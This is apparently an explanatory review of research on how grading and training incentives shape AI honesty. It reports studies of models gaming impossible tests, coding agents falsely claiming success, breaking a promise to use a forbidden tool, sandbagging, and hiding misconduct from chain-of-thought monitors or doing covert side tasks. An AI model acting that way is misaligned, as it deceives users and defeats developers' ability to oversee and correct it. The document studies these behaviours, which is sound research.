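Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured cheating in *ImpossibleBench* by making it impossible to pass the tests honestly. They altered the tests in existing programming benchmarks so that they contradicted the written task. In one problem, the correct count was 2, but the altered test required 3. They told the models to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong.

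Correct programs and honest explanations both fail these tests. Only a model that cheats can pass, so a developer who ranked models by pass rate would put the model that cheated most at the top.

On tasks drawn from real software projects, GPT-5 passed by cheating 76% of the time when one expected value was wrong and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. Some models edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognized the exact test and returned the expected answer, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true. On simpler, single-file problems with one wrong value, GPT-5 cheated 2.9% of the time.

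GPT-5's cheating rate on single-file problems with contradictory tests depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, ranging from 92% under the loosest version to 1% under the strictest. The loosest instructions were to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, so a model that cheated was still following one of the two.

Zhong and colleagues also let models flag an error in the task and ask for human intervention, which ended the run. On the software projects with contradictory tests, this option cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and that of o3, another OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%. It reduced Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less. Ending the run also removed later chances to cheat, but this probably explains little of the drop, since allowing repeated attempts had raised the average cheating rate only from 33% to 38%.

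The flag earned no points, and nobody trained the models to use it. Offering an accepted way to report a problem was enough to change two of the models' behavior, with a relatively small drop in performance on solvable tasks.

### Changing what a model believes its grader rewards

A biased grader does more damage if the model adjusts its behavior to what it thinks the grader wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this tendency reward-seeking. OpenAI collaborated on the study with Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior.

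The researchers trained the model further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers that treated the desired belief as fact. They did not just tell the model in its instructions what the grader rewards, because a capable model might disbelieve the instructions or recognize a test. The documents described what people and graders preferred, never how AI models behaved, so the model had no example to copy.

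A single belief would leave the result ambiguous. A model that learns that graders prefer one coding style may adopt it to please the grader, or because it infers that users like the style too. The researchers therefore trained two copies. One learned that the grader prefers a feature f and that another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers its opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

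rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite.

A positive result means that the model sides with the grader.

They first applied this to harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks, in four checkpoints (copies saved during training) from a capabilities-focused o3 training run with no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more as training progressed. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other.

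The researchers then repeated the experiment with honesty instead of coding style. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded secretly breaking the rules to complete a blocked task, while OpenAI's leadership wanted an honest admission of failure. The other set reversed these preferences. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then got a coding task that it could finish only with that tool.

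| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so almost all of the change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. The checkpoint may already have expected graders to reward completion, or the documents about completion may have had little effect. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level, which the researchers attribute to the amount of text about honesty and promises.

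In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. The gap was again small early in training and large later.

To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other evaluations, it worked for two versions, but the one trained to please the user leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favored the grader.

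They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in the first model and from 2 to 15 in the second. Redwood had independently judged that the first model had adopted cheating more strongly.

All of this validation used coding style, so applying the method to honesty assumes that it carries over. The evidence about training also comes from one run of one model family, and the researchers doubt that invented documents will keep working on models capable enough to recognize them as invented.

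The study measures how a model responds to beliefs about its grader that the researchers made up. It doesn't show that OpenAI's real graders penalized honest reports of failure. A grader that did so would probably have corrupted the late checkpoint more than the early one.

Released models may respond less to grading. A reply to the forum version of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* quotes a related experiment from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the safety report published with those models. Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being graded and mainly saw changes in style and presentation, with no egregious increase in misbehavior.

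### False claims of success in coding work

Yang and colleagues checked 435 coding-agent reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of real programming sessions, against records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. In a separate set of claims that users challenged and agents then admitted were wrong, 69% overstated success. Users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out such a problem.

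Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives a similar figure for the same collection. An AI judge found that agents oversold their work in 34.7% of 4,788 sessions, but did so severely in only 1.8%. Severe cases include inventing test results and misreporting changes that had already gone live. In Transluce's own coding sessions, the rates were 5.7% and 0.1%. About four-fifths of the SWE-chat sessions used Claude Opus 4.6, which several newer models have since replaced.

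*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on tasks they could have finished. The researchers asked agents to review a set of files, such as the code of a payments service, and describe how they had scoped the review. The files were short enough for every model to read in full. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

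In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. It admitted the gap in 152 of these, failed to mention it in 213, and falsely claimed a complete review in 409.

| Model | Incomplete reviews, out of 100 | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
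| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Agents that made the false claims missed defects the researchers had planted about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. A grader who read only the reports would have had little reason to score the two groups differently.

None of these three studies examined how developers trained the agents, so they show that false claims are common but not that graders caused them.

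### What system cards report

Developers now look for this behavior themselves. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's Claude 5 system cards include a score for "false completion claims" and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in its coding traffic.

Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's summary of Anthropic's card, reports a dishonest code summary rate of 4.6% for Fable 5, down from 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. Yet in Smyth and colleagues' test, 40 of Fable 5's 53 incomplete reviews were misleading. The two tests measure different things, and a model that summarizes its code honestly may still overstate how much it read.

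Later models haven't improved in every respect. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its other recent models, because it more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports progress on a related problem, that of models going beyond what they are authorized to do when a task is difficult or impossible. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But an agent can stay within its authorization and still report its results falsely. A later note in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

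These measurements were made on finished models, so an outsider can't use them to work out how many points an honest report of failure earned during training, or how often the training grader missed a false report. Yang and colleagues, citing earlier work, suggest that current rewards may favor correct code and answers that sound finished because faithful reporting is harder to measure.

### Did the model know it had failed?

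A model that falsely claims success may have learned to overclaim, or it may not have noticed the failure. The second explanation seems to fit one of Yang and colleagues' examples. An agent tried to repair a database setup and said the missing tables would now exist, but its code discarded every command because each one began with a comment. The agent discovered this only after the user reported the same errors.

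An agent's own records can make it less plausible that it didn't know its report was false. If it never opened a file, its records show that, although it may lose track in a long session or rely on another agent's word. Transluce's judge therefore checked whether an accurate report would have been easy to give. It rated a claim as severe if the agent's written reasoning showed that it knew the claim was false, so by its count such cases made up at most 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. The true share may be higher, because a model can know something without writing it down. Some actions show intent even without written reasoning, such as redefining "equals" to make every comparison true, which no programmer does by accident.

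Changing a model's incentive without changing its information gives stronger evidence. Both copies of the late o3 checkpoint had information about what they had promised, so a lack of it can't explain the 78-point difference between them. That test involved a broken promise, but most false reports of success don't. Researchers could use the same two sets of documents on ordinary failed tasks and separately ask each copy whether the work was finished. If both copies identify the failure equally well but one reports success more often, the model is overclaiming.

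The two explanations can also overlap, because training can teach a model not to check its work. Suppose an agent's work contains a mistake, and the grader gives one point for work it accepts as successful. If the agent checks, it finds the mistake and has probability r of repairing it. If it can't, it honestly reports failure and gets no points, so its expected score is r. If it doesn't check, it sincerely claims success and gets the point if the grader misses the mistake, which has probability m. Checking therefore lowers the expected score whenever m is greater than r. If m is 30% and r is 20%, the agent averages 0.2 points when it checks and 0.3 when it doesn't.

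Two observations fit this account. Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes agents that guessed which tests the grader would run, wrote a few easy ones of their own, and declared the task done once those passed. In Advani's data, Qwen3-Max-Thinking falsely claimed success in 79% of its failures, and it tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. Neither Fu nor Advani varied the reward to see whether the agents would check more.

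Agents made far fewer false claims in tau2-bench's telecom tasks, where the simulated user can see whether the problem is fixed. False claims made up 3% of failures there, compared with 45% to 48% in the airline and retail tasks. Advani warns that telecom is the only domain with this kind of check and may differ in other ways. The result also fits both explanations, since a user who can check makes false claims harder to get away with and also tells the agent that it has failed.

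## What happens when a model's visible reasoning and admissions are held against it?

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before its final answer. It can reveal things the answer leaves out, such as a plan to make tests pass without doing the task, so developers have other models read it for signs of misconduct. OpenAI uses this monitoring alongside safety training, behavioral tests and code review.

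A developer who finds such a plan may want to penalize it in training, but the penalty applies only if the model writes the plan down.

### Why the penalty falls on disclosure

Suppose a shortcut gains a model g points, and a monitor deducts k points whenever the reasoning mentions the shortcut, which happens with probability d. Taking the shortcut then changes the expected score by

g − dk.

The model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut, which loses it g points. It can also keep taking the shortcut but stop mentioning it, which loses it no points unless it has to write the plan down to carry it out. The table shows four models that each have 20 chances to take a shortcut, with g = 1 and k = 2.

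| Model | Gained from shortcuts | Deducted for mentions | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes every shortcut and mentions all of them | 20 | 40 | −20 |
| Takes no shortcuts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Takes every shortcut and mentions a quarter of them | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Takes every shortcut and mentions none | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Among the three models that take shortcuts, the one most open about them scores lowest. A developer who compared only the first two models would miss this and conclude that the penalty works.

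The monitor can also penalize a model that takes no shortcuts. A careful model may write that it could copy the expected value into the program, then reject the idea because it wouldn't solve the user's problem. If the monitor penalizes the mention, this model scores lower than an equally honest one that never wrote the idea down.

OpenAI reported in 2025 that penalizing a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct could make the misconduct harder to see without ending it. Anthropic later tested how much less a monitor catches when a model can learn from the monitor's reactions, by having Claude Mythos Preview rewrite records of known cheating to make them harder to detect. After one rewrite, the monitor still caught every type of cheating often enough to raise a severe alarm. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the types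 fell below that threshold.

Anthropic considers the second condition unrealistically hard because it doesn't train its models against these monitors. When a monitor finds cheating, the company tries to fix the cause, such as a faulty reward, and keeps the monitor as an independent check.

### Accidental exposure at Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026 both companies disclosed that they had mistakenly let some of their graders see models' reasoning. A grader may ignore the reasoning, but one looking for good work could easily mark down a model that writes about cheating or admits that it is guessing.

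In April, Anthropic reported that a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a training task). The affected episodes involved using a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases, the reward code included reward models trained on human preferences. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

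In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), gave new estimates of 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, 0.27% for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Opus 4.6. These figures count only exposed episodes that the company trained on, which may be why the Mythos Preview figure is below 8%. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had more than once found further leaks after believing it had removed almost all of them.

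OpenAI built a system to detect accidental grading of its models' reasoning, scanned past training runs, and found that it had happened. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses the post in which OpenAI announced this. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. AI graders that could read the reasoning scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training episodes.

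OpenAI concluded that exposing the reasoning to graders probably had no substantial effect on monitorability, which is how well someone can detect a model's behavior by reading its reasoning. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a standard monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found its monitorability score unaffected, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

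### How much damage did it do?

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. It estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about releasing the affected models. Its remaining concern is about effects too small or specific for OpenAI's tests to detect.

Comparing graders that can see the reasoning with graders that cannot has limited precision. Two graders that cannot see the reasoning will sometimes disagree if their instructions differ slightly. If they disagree 3% of the time, which Redwood considers plausible, the comparison could miss a 1% effect from seeing the reasoning.

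The monitorability score could also miss that a model has stopped making one rare kind of statement. Redwood imagines a model that mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and a grader that marks down only those episodes. The model learns to stop mentioning this desire, while the rest of its reasoning stays the same.

Redwood multiplies 0.1% by 1.5% to get the share of all episodes involved, but its answer is ten times higher than the correct one, 15 in a million. If training covered ten trillion tokens (pieces of text, typically a word or less), as Redwood guesses it might have, the correct share would be 150 million tokens. Redwood argues that even such a small fraction of a leading company's training could exceed the amount used in almost all research on how quickly reasoning becomes unreliable. The correction weakens that argument but doesn't refute it.

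OpenAI has some direct evidence from several experiments in which it deliberately exposed reasoning to graders. All but one affected more samples than the accidental exposure did in any released model. The properties OpenAI studied, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, did not change substantially. Redwood found this compelling for those properties but suspects that rare mentions of bad intentions may respond differently to training. OpenAI's staff told Redwood that its imagined case was unlikely, but could not share their reasons.

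Redwood estimated about a 3% chance that the exposure suppressed mentions of misaligned goals, or something similarly concerning. Even if it did, Redwood expects that a monitor would probably still catch the model planning a harmful action. Anthropic similarly argues that a model needs to write out the steps of complicated plans, so leaving a topic out of its reasoning limits its ability to plan about that topic. The greater loss would be evidence about the model's goals when it isn't acting on them.

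There is more evidence of damage at Anthropic. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In runs with long reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. In April, Anthropic did not know whether the exposure had significantly affected the model's reasoning. According to Mowshowitz, the August report attributes substantial damage to the exposure, citing SHADE-Arena, but finds no evidence that the reasoning became less faithful. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, so the higher success rate alone can't show how much the exposure contributed.

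Honest reasoning may face greater threats than accidental exposure. Penalizing bad behavior in a model's answers can also discourage it from mentioning that behavior in its reasoning. Developers also train new models on text from older ones, and Anthropic traces this lineage back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Mowshowitz concludes that the exposure permanently reduces how much anyone can rely on the reasoning of future Claude models too. Redwood considers penalties on answers and training on older models' text both plausibly more important than the small amount of exposure at OpenAI, and warns against focusing too much on exposure.

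### Could the companies have caught it sooner?

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* was more critical of Anthropic's procedures than of the damage. The 8% error was at least the company's second independent technical failure of this kind. An earlier one affected fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to prevent this.

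Redwood suggests that someone could have read 100 random samples of the exact input to the reward code. If 8% of episodes are exposed, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. At 0.01%, the chance is about 1%, so finding the earlier error would have required a different method.

One such method is a matched pair. The developer changes only the reasoning in a recorded episode and checks whether the score changes. A program can do this for a very large number of episodes, but it has to allow for random variation in graders' scores. Redwood estimates that noticing the 8% error would have taken a few hours, and that building a fairly reliable process to prevent such errors would have taken one person a couple of weeks. These estimates come from outsiders who describe their account of what happened inside Anthropic as wild speculation.

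Redwood also pointed out that Anthropic relied little on the readability of reasoning in its safety case, so it had less reason to prioritize protecting it. In the same article, published before OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of grading.

### Rewarding a separate confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to score a model's admissions of failure separately from the task. After the model answers, it receives a new message requesting a second output, the confession. In it, the model lists every instruction and goal the answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and mentions any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls.

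A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. Its score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that admits to cheating keeps the reward it got for the answer. This removes the model's reason to hide the cheating.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect honest confessions to score better even if the confession grader is easy to fool. They imagine a coding problem on which an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. The model earns more reward on average by using the trick. It must then report whether it did. If a false denial also has a 50% chance of fooling the confession grader, the model does best by admitting the trick, as long as that grader accepts true admissions more than 50% of the time.

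That should often be possible, because admitting a trick is much easier than solving the problem. The model can point to the line of code that fools the tests, and the grader only has to check that line instead of searching the whole answer for faults.

The table completes the example by assuming that the grader accepts honest confessions 80% of the time and that the answer and the confession are each worth one point. The last column shows what would happen if admitting a trick canceled the points the trick had earned.

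| What the model does | Answer | Confession | Total | Total if admission cancels the answer's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt and reports accurately | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Uses the trick and admits it | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Uses the trick and denies it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If the task and the confession are rewarded separately, the best policy is to use the trick and admit it, but if admission cancels the gain, the model does better to deny it. Neither arrangement makes an honest attempt the best policy, and OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behavior without preventing it. Developers could use confessions to find and repair the tasks that reward cheating, but penalizing the models that confess would bring back the incentive to deny.

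### What the experiments found

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating, hallucination and other faults. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

OpenAI calculates the 4.4% as a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model misbehaved. The model hid or missed about 9% of its failures if it misbehaved half the time, but 44% if it misbehaved a tenth of the time. OpenAI attributes almost all of the missed confessions to genuine confusion, for example when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

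A second experiment tested the argument about easily fooled graders by using a weaker model to judge both the answers and the confessions. The tasks set an exact word count for each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. In one example, the model being judged had to alternate sentences of 12 and 18 words. It wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whether or not the count was right, then admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

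As training went on, the judge became worse at detecting answers that broke the rule, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly 100% of its failures. This supports the claim that a judge too weak to find a fault can still confirm one that the model points out. The researchers did not repeat the training without rewarding confessions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from that reward. Word counts are also unusually easy to check once someone identifies the sentence.

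Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because the model rarely confessed to something it hadn't done even before training. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to say that it had failed an objective, instead of saying it was unsure whether the behavior had occurred. This makes confessions more useful, but the model may have become more thorough or decisive rather than more honest, since a model that says it is unsure whether it misbehaved isn't necessarily lying.

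Results appeared to get worse after training on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. During the test, the model learned that its developers would not release it if it scored above 50%. The trained model was less likely to confess fully to giving wrong answers to stay below that score. Barak and colleagues read the cases and found that most were borderline, because the model admitted submitting wrong answers but not its reason for doing so.

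Their explanation makes the result look less like a failure to confess, but the missing motive matters most. A developer who learns only that some answers were wrong might conclude that the model lacks the ability, which is the impression sandbagging is meant to create.

### What a confession can leave out

In a confession, a model answers a fixed set of questions. Barak and colleagues warn that it may answer them honestly without revealing a problem nobody thought to ask about. A chain of thought has no such format and can reveal unexpected problems. In their preliminary comparison, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the chain of thought, though confessions helped in some cases. Many of these tests measured whether a hint or bias had influenced the model, which is not the kind of wrongdoing confessions are meant to report.

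Confessions still worked when the model wrote no chain of thought. The confessing model also has access to the internal activations that produced its answer, which an outside monitor lacks. Barak and colleagues have not yet measured how much this access helps.

But a model cannot confess an error it did not notice. Rewarding confessions may encourage it to recheck its answer, and the word-count task shows that it can find some faults this way. If the model misunderstood the instructions or believes something false, though, it may sincerely confirm that its answer is correct. Confessions are therefore better suited to finding deliberate cheating than ordinary mistakes.

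The argument for honesty also depends on what kind of mistakes the judge makes. If they are occasional and random, honesty remains the best policy, just as the noisy raters in the first section still usually picked the better answer.

A biased judge makes the same mistakes consistently. Suppose a judge can easily detect 90% of a model's faults and accepts false denials of them only 10% of the time, but it hardly understands the other 10% and accepts false denials of those 95% of the time. It accepts honest admissions of either kind of fault 80% of the time. If each accepted answer scores one point, a model that always admits its faults averages 0.80 points, one that always denies them averages 0.185, and one that admits the easily detected faults but denies the others averages 0.815.

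Selective honesty gains a model little, and the whole gain comes from hiding faults that the judge cannot find on its own. If a model can tell these faults from the ones the judge can find, as a more capable model is more likely to, more training against the same judge would strengthen the habit of hiding them. A better judge, or a larger reward for the most serious accurate admission, would make full honesty more likely to be the better strategy. OpenAI's weak judge did not produce selective honesty, perhaps because it could easily verify an admitted error in a word count.

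### Teaching models to report their own faults

A simpler approach is to show the model examples of honest admissions. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. The model answered correctly in half of them and wrongly in the other half. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model always replied honestly.

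The researchers tested whether this honesty would carry over to much longer tasks of 20 to 150 turns. They gave the model an objective and told it to keep that objective secret. In one task, it had to tutor a user while trying to obtain their email address. In another, it had to book only American Airlines flights, even though they were far more expensive.

Afterward, the researchers asked the model directly whether it had a hidden goal. They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of admissions that were true) and recall R (the share of hidden goals that the model admitted):

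F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

The original model always denied having a hidden goal and scored 0. After training, the model scored 0.98 and falsely admitted to a hidden goal in at most 1% of cases. Further questioning recovered 28% to 100% of the details of the hidden goal, depending on the task, compared with none from the original model.

This is a striking result for so few examples, but the researchers had written the secrets into the model's instructions. A model might find it harder to recognize or describe a goal it acquired during training. The trained model also reported what its instructions told it to do, whether or not it had succeeded, so its admissions are not a reliable record of its actions. Questions about harm worked less well than direct questions about hidden goals, partly because some of the goals, such as booking expensive flights, were not obviously harmful.

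The method could also lead a model to disclose instructions that a business has good reason to keep confidential. The 1% rate of false admissions doesn't measure this risk, because the models in the comparison group had no secret instructions.

Anthropic used a related method to train Mythos Preview. It added training tasks in which the model had already done something wrong, such as exceeding its authorized access. These tasks trained the model to admit what had happened and avoid making it worse. They gave no reward for completing the original work, because rewarding that could have encouraged the model to commit the same violation less visibly.

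A bug in a similar dataset caused problems during the training of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic meant the model to learn to imitate only the admission in each example, but the bug also trained it to imitate the misconduct that came before. At that stage, the model was about twice as likely as Mythos Preview at a comparable point to continue harmful behavior that someone else had written into its earlier replies. Anthropic fixed the bug and restarted training from a point before the model had seen the data.

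Li and colleagues deliberately trained their model on both the wrong answer and the admission, because they wanted it to admit its own mistakes. When the training questions cover school-level facts, this lowers the model's accuracy on them, but when the training covers serious misconduct, it teaches the model to commit the misconduct it is supposed to report.

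## When do tests and step-by-step graders reject careful work?

A program that runs software tests or compares an answer with a key isn't affected by confident wording, but it can still reject a careful answer if whoever wrote the test or key made a mistake or checked for something the task never mentioned. Such faults are an inversion, rather than just noise, when they affect careful answers more often than careless ones.

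### Software tests that require unstated details

SWE-bench gives a model a bug report or feature request from a real software project, along with the code from before the developers dealt with it. It then grades the model's solution with hidden tests. The developers wrote most of these tests to check their own solution, so a test can depend on details that other correct solutions don't share.

In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, in which at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected many correct solutions. In another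 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem description left out.

One description asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentions. A working solution that uses any other name fails with an import error.

A model that has memorized the original solution can supply names that the tests require but the problem doesn't mention. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an unmentioned parameter called "edit_only", and GPT-5.2 recalled in its chain of thought roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI also got models from Anthropic and Google to reproduce details of some original solutions.

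The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model had failed them. It amounts to about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the 500, and the unaudited ones may contain more. Suppose one model solves 90% of the other 418 problems and none of the 82, while a second solves 85% of the 418 but has memorized enough to pass half of the 82. The first scores 75% and the second 79%, so the better programmer ranks lower. This is an inversion by correlation, because extra care on any one problem wouldn't have lowered the first model's score.

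OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro. A few months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of that test's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 of the 731 tasks as broken, and human engineers identified 249. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

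Some tests have the opposite fault and accept incomplete work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents tests of individual features and held back tests that combined those features. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed the hidden ones. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. Hidden tests are a good remedy, but Zhao and colleagues go too far in treating any gap between the two scores as gaming. An agent that built each feature honestly but failed to make them work together would also show a gap.

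### Wrong answer keys

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam with the help of outside experts, AI models and their own staff at Alibaba. They approved 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and could not settle 689. Some of the corrections were only to explanations, which don't affect the score. On questions where the team changed the problem or the answer, models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14% to 52%.

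Wrong answer keys can also make a well-calibrated model look overconfident, because its confident correct answers are counted as errors. GPT-5.2's calibration error on the corrected questions fell from 0.63 to 0.28.

Even so, these faults acted mostly like noise. After the corrections, scores on the whole exam rose by about 8 to 12 points, but the seven models in the main results kept the same order, apart from a broken tie. Part of the gain may come from clearer questions, or from AI models' role in proposing the corrections.

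*From Small to Large* (2026) found a similar pattern in medical questions. Removing 125 questions with suspect answer keys raised the accuracy of all twelve models by two to three points and left their ranking unchanged except for breaking one tie. *Jais 3* (2026), however, cites an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors, enough to affect rankings in the worst-affected subjects.

*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) reports two faults that penalized careful work. The first was in a set of 300 tax problems. The tax form requires entering zero if a certain subtraction gives a negative number, but the program that produced the answer key skipped this instruction, so 27 of the key's answers were wrong. A model that followed the form failed those problems, while one that ignored the instruction could pass. When Xiao and Cai corrected the key and regraded the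 same responses from three models, 61 responses gained credit and one lost it. At least 48 of the 61 had explicitly applied the rule.

The second fault penalized exact answers. In a tax test from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, the grading program deleted decimal points before reading the amount, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713 and rejected it, although it would have accepted $259,487. It also rejected every answer when the correct amount was zero. Fixing both problems raised accepted answers from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91, and moved GPT-6 Luna from first to last among the three models.

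Statistical methods can help find flawed benchmark questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) estimates models' abilities jointly with the properties of the questions. Of the questions it flagged, 81% were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. One reward model agreed with 78% of the labels identified as wrong, while its peers agreed with 38%, which suggests that the model had learned the benchmark's mistakes.

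### Asking a clarifying question

If a user asks who won the football championship, a careful assistant may need to ask which kind of football. A rater who sees only the next reply has to compare a complete answer with a clarifying question that gives no answer. If the rater gives the question no credit, the assistant scores the same for asking as for abstaining.

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) compared this kind of rating with one based on the outcome. They trained small models to ask clarifying questions, then trained them further in two ways. One used a reward model built on ratings of single replies to rank the candidate questions. In the other, a simulated user answered each question, and the ranking depended on whether the model's next reply gave that user the expected answer. The table shows F1 scores,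 in percent, for how well the final answers matched what different users wanted.

| Model | Answers directly | Asks, before further training | Asks, rated on the immediate reply | Asks, rated after the next turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.4 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.7 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 21.4 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Waiting for the next turn clearly produced more useful questions. But the models in the last three columns always ask, so the comparison doesn't show that ratings of the immediate reply favor direct answers over questions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that human raters favor direct answers, but did not measure this. Their simulated users knew the expected answer, and asking helped even on unambiguous questions, so the users' replies may have contained hints, although the researchers removed any that gave the answer away.

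To discourage needless questions, the researchers also trained models that could choose between asking and answering, favoring the direct answer when the two tied. These models asked about 56% to 61% of the time. They scored higher than models that always answered directly, but lower than the best models that always asked.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models often recognize that a question is ambiguous when asked about it, yet typically answer such questions more than 95% of the time. We would expect this if graders penalized clarifying questions, but the result doesn't show that they did.

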